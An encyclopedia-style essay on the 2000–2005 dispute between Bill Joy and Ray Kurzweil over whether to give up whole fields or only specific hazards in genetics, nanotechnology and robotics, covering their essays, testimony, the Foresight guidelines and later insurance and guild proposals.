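# Broad and Fine-Grained Relinquishment: The Joy–Kurzweil Dispute over Genetics, Nanotechnology and Robotics

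## How the dispute began and what it was about

The Joy–Kurzweil dispute was an argument between two American technologists, Bill Joy and Ray Kurzweil, over how much research humanity should give up for the sake of its own survival. It ran from 2000 to 2005, in magazine essays, on public panels and before a committee of the US Congress. Joy opened it with *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000), an essay in the magazine *Wired*. He warned that genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics would soon produce things able to copy themselves, that an accident or a malicious individual could make this power a threat to the whole species, and that people should therefore stop pursuing certain kinds of knowledge. Kurzweil accepted most of the warning but rejected the remedy. In *Promise and Peril* (2000), he proposed that scientists give up particular dangerous designs but continue research in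 the wider fields.

### Joy, Kurzweil and the meeting at Lake Tahoe

Joy cofounded the computer company Sun Microsystems and was its chief scientist in 2000. As a graduate student he had developed Berkeley Unix, a version of the Unix operating system, which he then adapted for the Internet. At Sun he helped design microprocessors and the software that became the programming language Java. Kurzweil thought people listened to Joy's warning because it came from inside the industry. He compared the reaction to the stir that the currency speculator George Soros caused with vaguely critical remarks about capitalism.

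Kurzweil was an inventor and forecaster who had founded nine companies since 1973. His biography in *The Societal Implications of Nanotechnology* (2003), the record of a House Committee on Science hearing at which he testified, gives the most prominence to a 1976 machine that read printed text aloud to blind people. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), he argued that technological progress speeds up exponentially because each generation of tools helps to build the next, and that most predictions fail because people assume progress will continue at today's pace.

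Joy and Kurzweil met in the fall of 1998 at Telecosm, a conference that the writer George Gilder held at Lake Tahoe. Joy missed Kurzweil's talk and the panel after it. He was sitting in the hotel bar with John Searle, a Berkeley philosopher who studies consciousness, when Kurzweil came over and resumed the panel's argument. Kurzweil said that humans would turn into robots or merge with them, and Searle said this was impossible because robots could not be conscious. Joy had heard such talk before and taken it for science fiction, but it struck him differently as a near-term forecast from someone with Kurzweil's record of building things that worked.

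Kurzweil gave Joy a partial preprint of *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, which came out the following year. William Dembski, a mathematician and philosopher who had moderated the conference's discussion of the book, gives a short, hostile summary of it in *Are We Spiritual Machines?* (Dembski, 2021). According to Dembski, Kurzweil predicted that within about thirty years people would scan their brains, load the result onto computers and live on as programs, and that anyone who declined would end up as something like a pet. Kurzweil presented this as a utopia of near immortality. After reading the preprint, Joy felt sure that Kurzweil was understating the chance of a bad outcome.

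The passage that troubled Joy most describes a future in which machines do everything better than people can, with two possible outcomes. If people let the machines make the decisions, they will gradually become so dependent on them that switching them off would amount to suicide. If people keep control, a small elite will hold it, and everyone else will be superfluous. Readers of the book learn only on the next page that Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, wrote the passage. His bombs had killed three people and badly injured a friend of Joy's, the computer scientist David Gelernter. Joy called Kaczynski's acts criminally insane but saw some merit in the reasoning.

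More than a year passed before Joy published anything about it. He showed the passage to friends, found similar predictions in a book by the roboticist Hans Moravec, and flew to Los Angeles to consult the computer designer Danny Hillis, who told him that the changes would come gradually and that people would get used to them. Then, in the summer of 1999, the physicist Brosl Hasslacher told Joy that electronics built from single molecules had become practical. Joy had expressed worry about nanotechnology in a 1989 conference talk, but had stopped worrying when physicists persuaded him that it might never work. Hasslacher's news revived that worry, adding to the one Kurzweil had given him.

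### Four terms

GNR is Joy's abbreviation for genetics, nanotechnology and robotics, where robotics includes human-level artificial intelligence. He grouped them because their products could all reproduce, so one organism or robot could become many, unlike a bomb, which explodes only once. He also thought them easier to misuse than twentieth-century weapons. Nuclear weapons had required rare materials and closely guarded information, at least for a time, but Joy expected that knowledge alone would be enough to misuse GNR.

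Molecular manufacturing is the proposed building of products by machines that place molecules with atomic precision. The engineer Eric Drexler described such machines in his 1986 book *Engines of Creation* and called them assemblers. Machines this small are useful only in billions or trillions, and Kurzweil observed in *Testimony of Ray Kurzweil on the Societal Implications of Nanotechnology* that the cheapest way to get that many is to have them copy themselves. Forty doublings turn one machine into about a trillion. The word "nanotechnology" also covers much less radical things. By 2003 people applied it to almost any technology with key features smaller than about 100 nanometers (billionths of a meter), including the computer chips of the day.

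Gray goo is an imagined disaster in which replicators escape and consume the living matter of the Earth. In a passage that Joy reproduces, Drexler pictured artificial "bacteria" that out-compete real ones, spread like pollen and reduce the biosphere to dust in days. The replicators need not be gray or gooey. Drexler's point was that they might be superior in evolutionary terms and still have no value to anyone. Joy feared that a simple laboratory accident could cause such a disaster.

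Relinquishment is a decision not to develop a technology, or not to pursue a kind of knowledge, because it is too dangerous. Broad relinquishment means giving up a whole field, such as nanotechnology. Fine-grained relinquishment means giving up specified hazardous designs, applications or disclosures while the field continues. Kurzweil used "relinquishment" for both, which can make him look inconsistent. In 2000 he endorsed "relinquishment at the right level." Three years later, in an article for *CIO Magazine* excerpted in Boing Boing's *Kurzweil and Joy on the 21st century* (2003), he called relinquishment "completely ineffectual as a strategy," referring to the broad kind.

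### Chronology

The first attempt to write safety rules for molecular manufacturing came before Joy's essay, so Kurzweil could cite it as an example of fine-grained relinquishment when he replied.

- February 19–21, 1999: The Foresight Institute, which Drexler had started to prepare society for nanotechnology, and the Institute for Molecular Manufacturing held a workshop in Monterey, California. The participants, Drexler among them, agreed on draft guidelines for safe development.
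- April 2000: *Wired* published Joy's essay. On April 1 Joy and Kurzweil both took part in a symposium at Stanford, which the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter organized around the question whether "spiritual robots" would replace humanity by 2100. An attendee who signed as csy, in *Summary Of Symposium On Spiritual Machines*, reported a packed hall and a packed overflow room.
- May–June 2000: The Foresight Institute invited Joy to discuss its draft. According to the Foresight Institute's *Foresight Guidelines*, he made several constructive suggestions, one of them that developers should have to carry insurance. The institute announced the first public version on June 14, in *Foresight Publishes Guidelines for Development of Nanotechnology* (2000).
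- October 23, 2000: The trade paper *Interactive Week* published Kurzweil's reply, "Promise and Peril."
- April 9, 2003: Kurzweil testified before the House Committee on Science, which was considering a bill to fund nanotechnology research. The charter for the hearing discusses Joy's essay, along with *Prey*, Michael Crichton's 2002 novel about a swarm of predatory nanorobots.
- September 2003: Joy left Sun Microsystems.
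- September 2005: Kurzweil published *The Singularity Is Near*, a long book on the merger of human and machine intelligence that takes up relinquishment again.
- October 17, 2005: The *New York Times* ran an article under both men's names. Kurzweil and Joy (2005), in *A recipe for destruction*, objected to the publication of the full genome of the 1918 influenza virus.

The last entry would be odd if the two had been simple opponents.

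### What they agreed on, and where they parted

Organizers liked to book Joy and Kurzweil together as the pessimist and the optimist. But in *The 21st Century* (2001), the text of a talk from November 2000, Kurzweil says that when a panel had other members he usually ended up on Joy's side, because somebody would attack the feasibility of the technology and the discussion would rarely get past that. At Harvard that fall, a Nobel laureate had said self-replicating nanotechnology was a hundred years away. Kurzweil answered that this was a fair estimate at the current rate of progress, but that the rate was doubling every decade, so the wait would be more like 25 years. (Smooth doubling gives about thirty.) His estimate depended on the doubling rate, which came from his own model of technological history.

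Joy and Kurzweil expected these technologies at around the same time. Joy thought the breakthrough to assemblers was quite likely within twenty years and an intelligent robot was possible by 2030. Kurzweil thought nanotechnological replicators were at least one decade away, and probably more than two. According to a publisher's biography, he predicted human-level machine intelligence for 2029. Although Kurzweil was the more optimistic of the two, he did not treat human survival as assured. Joy quotes him as giving humanity "a better than even chance of making it through."

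Many people rejected the premise that the two men shared. The Register's *Sun scientist Joy on the future that doesn't need us* praised Joy for raising the subject but doubted that a robotic world was possible "in our lifetimes, if at all." Kurzweil told Congress that a consensus now regarded nanoscale assembly as feasible, but he seems to have overstated his case, since the charter for the same hearing reports that many experts had dismissed Joy's predictions as science fiction. The genetic part of the premise had stronger support, since biologists were already altering self-reproducing organisms, and Kurzweil expected that an ordinary college laboratory would soon be able to make a pathogen more dangerous than nuclear weapons.

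Joy and Kurzweil disagreed less about the benefits. Joy wrote that each of the three technologies offered "untold promise." He expected genetic engineering to treat or even cure most diseases, and he thought rice with added vitamin A was probably a good thing, given proper care. Kurzweil listed more benefits, including remedies for pollution, poverty and aging. But Joy doubted that near immortality was worth the risks, or that material progress was what made people happy.

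Because he and Joy agreed on so much, Kurzweil came to describe their dispute as narrow. He wrote in *Promise and Peril* that both believed technology would and should advance, and that if they disagreed it was "on the granularity of relinquishment that is both feasible and desirable." By granularity he meant whether to give up a whole field or a single type of device. He repeated the sentence almost word for word to Congress in 2003. He was much sharper in the November 2000 talk, where he called Joy's prescription "basically totalitarian."

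Joy described the difference another way. In an endorsement printed with Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near*, he counted himself among those who differed with its author "on the balance of promise and peril." That disagreement about how bad things are likely to get affects the choice of remedy. A short list of forbidden designs will look sufficient to someone who expects the benefits to dominate and defenses to catch most of what slips through, but a rule that works most of the time is much less useful to someone who thinks one escape could end human life.

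Kurzweil's alternative can work in practice only if someone can find out when a laboratory has built what it promised not to build, and stop it. It also requires that those who keep the promise don't lose so much to those who break it that they soon break it too. This second condition is especially awkward for Kurzweil, because he had argued against Joy that in a competitive world giving up technological advance would be "economic suicide for individuals, companies and nations."

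## What Joy asked the world to give up

Joy arrived at relinquishment by ruling out everything else he could think of. He had described the danger in public before. In October 1999, at a ceremony for new members of the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, he warned that the coming century's most powerful technologies would be small, portable and within the reach of small groups. But in the printed talk, Joy's *Technology and Humanity Reach A Crossroads* (2000), he asked only for a discussion of what people wanted to become. The *Wired* essay, six months later, added an argument for giving things up. It has five steps:

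1. The products of GNR can copy themselves, so one accident or attack can grow without further help from whoever started it.
2. Knowledge alone will be enough to make them, so individuals and small groups will be able to cause destruction that used to take a state.
3. Humanity cannot save itself by moving into space.
4. Defensive shields will not save the people who stay behind.
5. People must therefore limit the development of technologies that are too dangerous, which means limiting their pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge.

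Joy called the threat in the first two steps "knowledge-enabled mass destruction" to compare it with the twentieth century's weapons of mass destruction.

### Copying and knowledge

In *Killjoy*, a Salon interview from April 10, 2000, Joy gave seven reasons why GNR would be harder to regulate than nuclear technology. Two concern self-replication. Copying lets one person's act spread widely, and nobody can recall an organism once it is released. The others were the speed of progress, the commercial money at stake, the low cost of the tools, the blurred line between machines and living things, and the difficulty of predicting outcomes in detail. As a small example of the copying effect, he cited that February's attacks on websites, in which he thought one person had probably brought down the Web with replicated code.

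Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, wrote in a passage reposted by the Foresight Institute that autumn that there was no evidence that non-biological nanomachines could, even in principle, manage their own energy, break down raw materials or copy a description of themselves. He compared fearing their escape to worrying about the side effects of time travel. The engineer Toth-Fejel (2000) added in *Why the future needs Bill Joy*, a line-by-line reply, that nobody had built such a machine in the half century since John von Neumann described the first model of one. Joy's evidence that they could be built was thin. He cited a protein fragment, 32 amino acids long, that helps to assemble copies of itself, which is far simpler than a machine that can feed itself in the wild. These objections don't apply to genetics, because viruses and bacteria already replicate, and Joy's own favorite illustration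 was a flu virus. His first premise is therefore secure for organisms but speculative for nanomachines and robots.

Most of the argument rests on the claim about knowledge. Joy told Salon that if many companies had disastrous technology in their laboratories, managing them would be difficult but "not inconceivable." Every person in the world having it was another matter. He said in the same interview that he wasn't worried about commercial companies. (He was not consistent about this. In Walker's *An Interview with Bill Joy*, also from 2000, he said that a normal business venture with a disastrous and unforeseen outcome worried him more than a James Bond megalomaniac did.)

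Joy expected that anyone would eventually be able to design a new disease, and that people would also be able to manufacture whatever they could design. He based this on Moore's law, the observation that computing power doubles about every 18 months. Thirty years at that rate makes twenty doublings, or a factor of about a million, and he expected biology and nanotechnology to become work that people do on computers.

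The second half of that forecast is the weak part, because a faster computer helps someone design a virus but does not grow it. Joy acknowledged to Walker that genetic engineers still needed laboratory experiments, but he expected this barrier to shrink over time and eventually disappear. He did not explain how. Castillo noted in *Chief Sun Scientist Worries About Technology's Effects*, a report of a speech at Harvard in May 2000, that Joy did not describe specifically how knowledge itself would work as a weapon.

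Events over the next few years partly supported Joy's claim about "knowledge alone." By 2004 he could point out that scientists had assembled the polio virus in a laboratory, and in 2006 he cited an article in *Science* to the effect that the 1918 flu virus was too dangerous to send by courier, so researchers who wanted it should reconstruct it themselves. In both cases a published sequence could replace a sample of the virus, so obtaining the material was not a barrier, as it is with nuclear weapons. But the work still required trained people in equipped laboratories, so "knowledge plus an ordinary laboratory" would have been more accurate. This correction doesn't remove the reason for Joy's alarm, because the people with that knowledge and equipment, though fewer than the whole world, still far outnumber the governments with nuclear weapons.

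Ken Culver, an executive at the drug company Novartis who shared a panel with Joy in early 2001, raised a simpler objection. According to a press report circulated as *Bill Joy again*, he argued that bioterrorism hadn't happened despite all the talk about it. This is weak evidence against Joy's forecast, which was about what people would be able to do within twenty or thirty years.

### Escape, and the case for stopping

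Some people who took the danger seriously wanted to settle the galaxy, using probes that replicate as they travel. Joy replied that somebody would have to take responsibility for the billions left behind, and that the settlers would probably bring their problems with them or find that the problems had followed them.

Chris Peterson of the Foresight Institute worked out a version of the second reply, which Toth-Fejel quotes. Suppose a $100 billion ship leaves at 1 percent of the speed of light, and engineering then improves at the pace of Moore's law. Eighteen months later a $50 billion ship leaves at 2 percent, and it catches up after another eighteen months. The calculation implies that nobody can outrun the technology, but it assumes that someone on Earth is still building ships. Hostile intelligent robots might do that, but a plague or gray goo would not. A distant colony could outlive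 either of those disasters, even if it did nothing for the people at home. Joy's moral complaint shows that escape would be unfair, but not that it would fail. Toth-Fejel also thought that settlers could try out new forms of society, as the founders of the United States had, and that people on Earth could copy whatever worked. The better reason for discounting space is that Joy expected the danger within a few decades, and a colony able to survive without supplies from Earth would have had to be ready by then.

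Joy dismissed defensive shields just as briefly, arguing that people could not build them in time and that their side effects would be at least as dangerous as the threat. He therefore called relinquishment "the only realistic alternative I see."

Ruling out the alternatives to relinquishment is not enough to justify it, because relinquishment has to pass the same tests. In his conversation with Walker, Joy rejected biological defense because a defender would have to stop every virus, known and unknown. A ban faces much the same problem, because if one escaped replicator can destroy the biosphere, one laboratory that ignores the ban is enough to cause the disaster. Yet Joy described verifying a ban as a difficult problem "but not an unsolvable one," and he never gave shields the same benefit of the doubt.

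The philosopher Max More attacked Joy's conclusion in *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000), published by the Extropy Institute, which promoted the use of technology to overcome human limits. More put the chance of worldwide relinquishment at practically zero and thought that partial relinquishment would be worse than none, since it would disarm only responsible people. He also compared Joy's reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that one should believe in God because the possible loss from disbelief is infinite. A huge possible loss can justify a burdensome precaution only if the precaution makes the loss less likely. If relinquishment doesn't, the sick and the poor wait longer for help with no gain in safety. This seems right, but it depends heavily on More's "practically zero," for which he offered little evidence beyond the failure to stop the spread of nuclear weapons.

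Michael Dertouzos, a computer scientist at MIT, doubted that anyone could draw up the list of things to avoid. In a reply excerpted by the Foresight Institute, he said that people still can't tell whether cars have been good or bad for society on balance, but Joy wanted such judgments in advance. Joy, however, only needed to know whether a technology could kill everyone. That question is narrower than whether cars have been good on balance and, for an engineered virus that spreads easily, probably easier to answer.

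### How broad the proposal was

Kurzweil took Joy to be asking for a halt to whole fields, and his reply of October 2000 argues against abandoning an area as broad as nanotechnology. Other readers understood Joy's essay the same way. According to More, Joy wanted an end to genetic engineering, molecular nanotechnology, robotics "and all associated fields." In a friendlier newspaper article, *Manifest Technology*, Dixon (2000) described a possible voluntary relinquishment of scientific research in the three areas and remarked that Joy offered few other practical suggestions.

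Joy asked the world to give up only "the technologies that are too dangerous" and "certain kinds of knowledge," and he gave no complete list of either. On enforcement, he wrote of verifying the relinquishment of "certain GNR technologies." He said verification would be hard to the extent that inspectors could not tell relinquished activities from legitimate ones, a problem that arises only if legitimate work continues alongside them. He seems to have meant the list to come later, because he wrote that humanity would have to agree on what it wanted before it could understand "what we can and should relinquish."

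The best evidence for the broad reading is Joy's statement about his own work. On May 5, 2000, in a talk at the headquarters of the National Science Foundation in Virginia, he announced, "I won't work on nanotechnology." Jackson, in *Sun's Bill Joy doubts good things will come in small packages*, reported the remark three days later. It covers the entire field, with no exception for harmless uses. But Joy was describing a personal choice, and in the same talk he suggested only limits on some research for everyone else. He made that choice partly because he preferred to work on highly reliable computer systems, which he believed would help defenders more than attackers. He told Salon that a burglar can look for the one house with a broken alarm, while the owner of each house needs an alarm that works.

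By the autumn Joy was playing down his proposal. At a conference in Maine he said that he was simply calling for a return to common sense, and a report reposted by the Foresight Institute called it a misreading to think he wanted to ban any type of research. That description understates his proposal, because limiting the development of dangerous technologies requires stopping some types of research. At Carnegie Mellon University that same autumn, he repeated that individuals' access to information needed limits.

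Joy did not ask anyone to stop making computers faster. This is hard to explain on either reading, because his case for knowledge-enabled mass destruction depends on computers a million times as powerful as those of 2000. He told Salon that the speed of personal computers was largely beyond his control. He said he had sent his essay to Andy Grove and Gordon Moore of the chip maker Intel, and "that's all I can do."

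The narrow wording is also hard to reconcile with Joy's premises. If knowledge is enough to build the most dangerous device, then researchers who leave it unbuilt but publish everything around it will still have given others the means to build it. Kurzweil pressed this point at Carnegie Mellon, where he said that to prevent the disaster Joy feared, "you'd basically have to stop all technological development," probably under a militaristic state. His reading captures the implications of Joy's argument fairly well, though it is a poor account of what Joy wrote. Joy could avoid calling for a complete stop only by controlling who received dangerous knowledge, so that some people could go on acquiring it. His later proposals moved in that direction.

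Joy's vagueness was partly deliberate. In *Hope Is a Lousy Defense*, Reiss (2003) told Joy that he hadn't written about what needed to be done. Joy replied that the article "wouldn't have been as striking" if it had included a set of solutions. He said he had published a short list of suggestions in the *Washington Post* soon after the article and wished it had received more attention.

### Inspectors, oaths and secrets

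Joy was more specific about enforcement than about what to ban. He regarded biological weapons as a precedent for relinquishment and wanted similar inspections, but "on an unprecedented scale," because companies did most GNR research. Inspectors would have to work online as well as visit laboratories, and companies would have to open their files to them. Joy supposed that new forms of intellectual property protection could make this bearable for companies. He expected strong resistance to the loss of privacy and freedom.

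Inspectors would also need help from insiders. Joy asked scientists and engineers to adopt a code of conduct resembling the Hippocratic oath, and to report violations "even at high personal cost." He was responding to Hans Bethe, a physicist who had worked on the first atomic bomb and had called on all scientists to stop work on weapons of mass destruction. A similar oath already existed. The Christian Science Monitor's *'Do no harm,' scientists are told* reprinted one from the Institute for Social Invention in London, in which scientists, engineers and executives vow to practice their profession "with conscience and dignity." An oath and a duty to report might well catch a reckless company, where dozens of people know what is going on. They would do much less to stop the lone malicious individual of Joy's second premise, who would not take the oath and would have no colleagues to report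 violations.

Joy suggested to Salon that a company studying a dangerous virus might receive an unpublished patent, which would protect its rights while keeping the details out of circulation. He immediately disliked the idea. He didn't see how anyone could enforce a secret patent, and it reminded him of trials in Kafka where the accused never learns the charge. But he thought there had to be some limit on people's actions, the information or the tools. The patent idea conflicts with the openness in his essay unless inspectors see everything while the public sees less, which would give the inspectors a great deal of power.

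He left open who they would be. At Harvard, according to Castillo, he stopped short of proposing a body to oversee technology, but thought the law would have to distinguish more precisely between speech and a weapon once computer code could be either, and that this might take an amendment to the US Constitution. He had also asked the American Academy of Arts and Sciences to take up the subject. The Academy held meetings in 2000 and 2001, and its *Governance of Innovation in the Biosciences* records that a working group on biotechnology examined the claim by Joy and others that existing legal, economic and social controls were dangerously inadequate.

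### Insurance and guilds, 2003 to 2006

The main sources for Joy's later position are three magazine pieces. In the interview with Reiss, published in *Wired* in December 2003, shortly after Joy left Sun, he stood by everything in the essay. He had since written two book manuscripts. The first was a warning, which he thought the attacks of September 11, 2001 had made unnecessary. The second was a set of prescriptions, which he was holding back because they didn't satisfy him. He now said that scientific communities had to police themselves, and that he was not asking government to do it because centralized strategies don't work. He told Reiss that it would take a catastrophe to make scientists accept being told what to do.

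The next piece was a profile by Jon Gertner in the *New York Times Magazine* in early June 2004. A digest of it, New York Times' *Proceed With Caution* (2004), is dated June 7. Joy put the chance of a "civilization-changing event" as high as 50 percent and thought a pandemic was a likely form. He wanted to force businesses to insure themselves against catastrophe if their peers judged their research risky, and he wanted guilds of scientists with authority to limit access to dangerous ideas. According to the excerpts in the Foresight Institute's *Bill Joy in NYT*, these measures would restrain a company because a guild could refuse it genomic information, the cost of insurance could bankrupt it, or the liabilities could scare off investors. "Perhaps there would be secrets," Joy said, and gave the genetic code of the plague or the flu as an example.

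Huang (2006) interviewed Joy, by then a venture capitalist, for *New Scientist* in *How much do we need to know?*, published on June 17, 2006. Joy proposed to "price catastrophe into the cost of doing business" instead of relying on regulation. Actuaries would estimate each product's risk, dangerous products would become expensive, and companies would withdraw the most expensive ones. He still wanted limits on some information and called the continued publication of pathogen sequences "really quite dangerous."

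Insurers set premiums project by project. A laboratory with a one-in-a-million chance each year of starting an epidemic that costs a trillion dollars would owe at least a million dollars a year, while a harmless laboratory in the same field would owe almost nothing. A premium high enough to close a project down would in effect ban only that project.

Joy had already printed the main objection to such a scheme in a footnote to the *Wired* essay. It quoted David Forrest, who had considered making nanotechnology developers pay for any harm they caused, whether or not they were at fault. Forrest concluded that no developer could cover the destruction of the biosphere, so in theory nobody should ever develop the technology. Joy remarked that this left only government regulation, "not a comforting thought." An insurer could not cover that loss either, and no policyholders would survive to claim.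 Actuaries also work from past losses, and they had none for engineered pandemics. The scheme makes more sense for disasters that people survive, and Joy's expectations had shifted toward those. He told Huang that he did not believe humanity would become extinct this century, "though we could make a pretty big mess."

Malicious individuals would not buy insurance, so Joy's proposal relied entirely on the guilds keeping their secrets to stop them. He did not explain how a guild would bind scientists in other countries, or who would force companies to insure if government stayed out of it.

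Kurzweil wrote in 2006 that Joy, too, rejected the relinquishment of major fields. Joy's words and investments from that year fit the claim. He told Huang that carbon nanotubes, tiny carbon cylinders that are a standard nanotechnology product, had "incredible properties" for fuel cells and clean water, and that his firm had dedicated $100 million to such new materials. Six years earlier he had refused to work on nanotechnology at all. But he did not tell Reiss or Huang that he had ever held the broad view or had given it up, and in 2003 he had endorsed the whole of the original essay. Kurzweil's statement fairly describes Joy's position in 2006, but it cannot establish what Joy meant in 2000, when he left the list blank.

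## Kurzweil's counterproposal: give up specific hazards, not whole fields

Joy did not specify in 2000 which technologies to give up. In his reply that October, Kurzweil named two. He proposed that nanotechnologists agree not to build machines that can copy themselves in a natural environment, a rule he took from the Foresight Institute, or self-copying machines that carry their own copying instructions. He treated this fine-grained relinquishment as part of professional ethics, a promise that responsible engineers would make to one another.

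### The levels of relinquishment

Kurzweil arrived at these two rules by rejecting broader ones. The broadest was Kaczynski's call to renounce all technology. Speaking to Congress in 2003, Kurzweil placed the environmentalist Bill McKibben's position close to Kaczynski's, although McKibben wanted people to keep the technology they had and only stop looking for more. (McKibben compared technology to beer: a second glass may be better than the first, but almost anyone will regret the eighth.) Kurzweil ranked giving up whole fields next, followed by giving up specific hazards, the only level he endorsed.

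"Specified hazards" covers prohibitions of very different sizes, so it helps to divide it into classes of designs, applications and publications.

| What people give up | Example | What they keep |
|---|---|---|
| All technology | Kaczynski's demand | Preindustrial life |
| A whole field | Zambia's refusal of genetically modified food aid | Conventional crops |
| A class of designs | Bullets that leave glass in the body | Other bullets |
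| An application | Lasers that permanently blind soldiers | Lasers for surgery and measurement |
| A publication | Kurzweil's silence about engineered germs in the 1980s | The research itself |

*Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (Scharre and Lamberth, 2022) describes both weapons bans. A treaty on conventional weapons prohibits arms that leave fragments X-rays cannot detect, because surgeons have trouble finding glass in a wound and the extra suffering brings no military advantage. That ban depends on how the weapon is made, while the laser ban depends on purpose, since armies also use lasers to measure distance. Even so, the laser ban comes close to banning a design, because it covers lasers built specifically to blind.

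Kurzweil gave an example from his own writing. While working on his first book in the mid-1980s, he worried that a skilled person with fairly ordinary equipment could alter a germ and create a new disease, so he left the subject out. He recalled in *The Singularity Is Near* that he did not want to turn on the radio one day and hear that somebody had got the idea from him. Critics then complained that the book ignored the dangers of technology. By 1997, after about ten years of silence, he thought the film *Outbreak* and other publicity had made the idea familiar enough to discuss.

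### Why he would not give up a field

Kurzweil's case against stopping a whole field begins with the benefits people would lose. In 2000 he wrote that biotechnology had already given patients human insulin and better treatments for AIDS. He asked whether anyone should tell people with cancer that society was canceling all bioengineered treatments because somebody might misuse the methods. By 2005 he had a more specific example in Golden Rice, a crop genetically engineered to supply the raw material for vitamin A. He wrote that half a million children a year were going blind for lack of the vitamin, and that opponents of genetically modified food had delayed the rice by at least five years. He wanted regulators to test each modified crop separately rather than treat them all as hazardous, as the opponents did.

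He also argued from history that few people in 2000 would have gone back to the short, disease-filled lives of two centuries earlier, although people of that time would have thought it mad to live beside enough nuclear weapons to kill every mammal. The comparison is fair, but only a civilization that has survived its technology can make it, so it is poor evidence about a technology that might leave no survivors.

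Even very large benefits are not enough to rule out broad relinquishment. Suppose, generously, that nanotechnology would end all disease and aging, as Kurzweil hoped, and that giving it up would delay this by ten years. About 55 million people were dying each year in the early 2000s, so about 550 million would die during the delay, or 8.5 percent of a world population of 6.5 billion. Broad relinquishment would save more lives than it lost if it cut the chance of human extinction by more than 8.5 percentage points, even without counting people not yet born. Kurzweil rated humanity's chance of survival as only "better than even," so a cut of that size was possible. To reject broad relinquishment, he also had to show that stopping a field would not make anyone safer, and he argued that it would not because the research would move underground.

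Kurzweil next argued that a government could not stop nanotechnology. He told Congress that it advanced by hundreds of small steps, "each benign in itself," on many fronts and for many purposes. Chip makers were making things smaller to build faster computers, and drug makers were doing so to get medicines to the right tissue. By his measurements, the parts in electronic and mechanical devices were shrinking by a factor of 5.6 in each dimension every decade. At that rate, a part 100 nanometers wide in 2003 would be about 18 nanometers wide in 2013 and 3 in 2023, roughly the width of a dozen atoms. (In 2005 he gave the factor as about four, which would make the 2023 width 6 nanometers instead.) Nobody was in charge of this work, and a government would have to halt miniaturization everywhere to end it.

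This is a good argument about nanotechnology in the loose sense. Joy was afraid of assemblers, though, and chips do not turn into assemblers by getting smaller. Somebody would have to design a machine that gathers material, finds energy and copies itself. In 2005, Kurzweil reasoned similarly that physicists were unlikely to stumble on a catastrophic chain reaction in a particle accelerator, because even an atomic bomb requires an exact arrangement of materials that nobody produces by accident. If an assembler is equally unlikely to arise by accident, engineers could refuse to build one and carry on with the hundreds of harmless projects. That supports Kurzweil's proposal but undercuts his statement to Congress that nobody could give up nanotechnology "without essentially relinquishing all of technology." A government could at least single out attempts to build assemblers, a category much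 narrower than miniaturization and much broader than his two rules.

### If the good and the bad are entangled

Kurzweil also argued that nobody can separate the benefits of technology from its dangers. He quoted "one observer" on this point and only afterward identified him as Kaczynski, much as he had done in the book that alarmed Joy. The passage describes modern technology as "a unified system" whose good parts people cannot keep without the bad. It gives the example of medicine, which depends on progress in chemistry, physics, biology and computer science, and on an economy rich enough to pay for the equipment. Kurzweil agreed, but unlike Kaczynski he thought the whole system was worth having. In *The Unabomber's Ethics*, Moen similarly finds the main weakness of Kaczynski's case in how he evaluated technology. Kaczynski used standards that make technology bad almost automatically, and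 he offered no argument for them.

This premise is odd for someone who wants to give up specific hazards. If people cannot remove the bad parts of technology, they cannot remove self-replicating machines either, and narrow prohibitions should fail along with broad ones. Kaczynski drew this conclusion. Three paragraphs after the one Kurzweil quoted, he dismissed codes of ethics for genetic engineering because he thought the temptation to use such a powerful tool would soon wear down any code that kept it to a minor role. Later in the manifesto, he wrote that fighting the threats of technology separately would be futile.

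But Kaczynski had a different sort of "bad part" in mind. Kurzweil's quotation replaces the words "in favor of freedom" with an ellipsis after "industrial society cannot be reformed." Kaczynski argued that modern medicine brings the whole industrial system with it, and that the system as a whole takes away people's freedom. That loss comes from everything working together, so no rule about a single device could prevent it. A laboratory can, however, decline to build a single device such as a machine that consumes the biosphere.

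The best defense of Kurzweil starts from Kaczynski's example of medicine, which needs chemistry but not nerve gas. Knowledge, instruments and trained people serve both good and bad ends, while some products made with them serve only one. Governments have banned chemical weapons without closing the chemical industry, and Scharre and Lamberth count the modern ban among the most successful arms control agreements, although some states have violated it. On this view, Kaczynski was right about research but wrong about products, so banning particular products can work where banning research cannot.

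This defense holds when the benefits do not depend on the forbidden product and when getting from the shared research to that product takes a further step, large enough that someone could refuse to take it.

Kurzweil (2024), in *The Promise and Peril of AI*, observed that a drone carrying medicine to a hospital cut off by rain could later carry explosives to the same hospital. Banning the drone would also stop the medicine deliveries, so people can forbid only the harmful use.

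Genetics often fails on the second point. In 2001, researchers in Australia who were trying to make a contraceptive for mice added a gene to mousepox, a relative of smallpox, and accidentally produced a strain that defeated the mousepox vaccine. To prevent this, a rule would have had to cover that type of experiment, and someone would have had to foresee the danger. Giving up weapons projects would not have helped, because the researchers were not working on a weapon.

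Later writers have argued that the entanglement begins with knowledge itself. In *ASI existential risk*, a talk on artificial superintelligence, Nielsen (2025) argued that the danger lies in the power such systems would confer and in lower barriers to making dangerous technologies. In a passage that *Alignment is confinement* (2025) quotes, he wrote, "Deep understanding of reality is intrinsically dual use," meaning that it serves both harmless and harmful purposes. The defense of Kurzweil already grants that research is entangled, so this point does not refute it, but makes it depend on how hard it is to turn understanding into a product. Chemical weapons require factories and stockpiles. If Joy was right that the next weapons would not, a rule against the product would be very hard to enforce.

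### From giving up to regulating

In 2000 Kurzweil treated relinquishment and regulation separately. He made fine-grained relinquishment part of engineers' ethics and listed oversight by regulatory bodies afterward, among "other protections." He kept the same arrangement in 2003. He also applied them to different dangers. Relinquishment was for replicators, while he told Congress that existing rules on food, drugs and materials were enough for the near-term products of nanotechnology, such as plastics with tiny particles in them.

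*The Singularity Is Near* blurs the distinction between relinquishment and regulation. In its eighth chapter, on the dangers of GNR, Kurzweil wrote that regulations on safety were "essentially fine-grained relinquishment" and would remain appropriate. Two paragraphs later he kept the old list of "other protections," so regulation appears both as relinquishment and as an addition to it. His wording about government had also softened. The Foresight Institute's *Fine-grained relinquishment of nanotechnology* reprints part of his article for *CIO Magazine*, in which he warned against attempts to control these technologies "through highly restrictive regulation or in dark government programs." The parallel sentence in the book mentions only secretive government programs.

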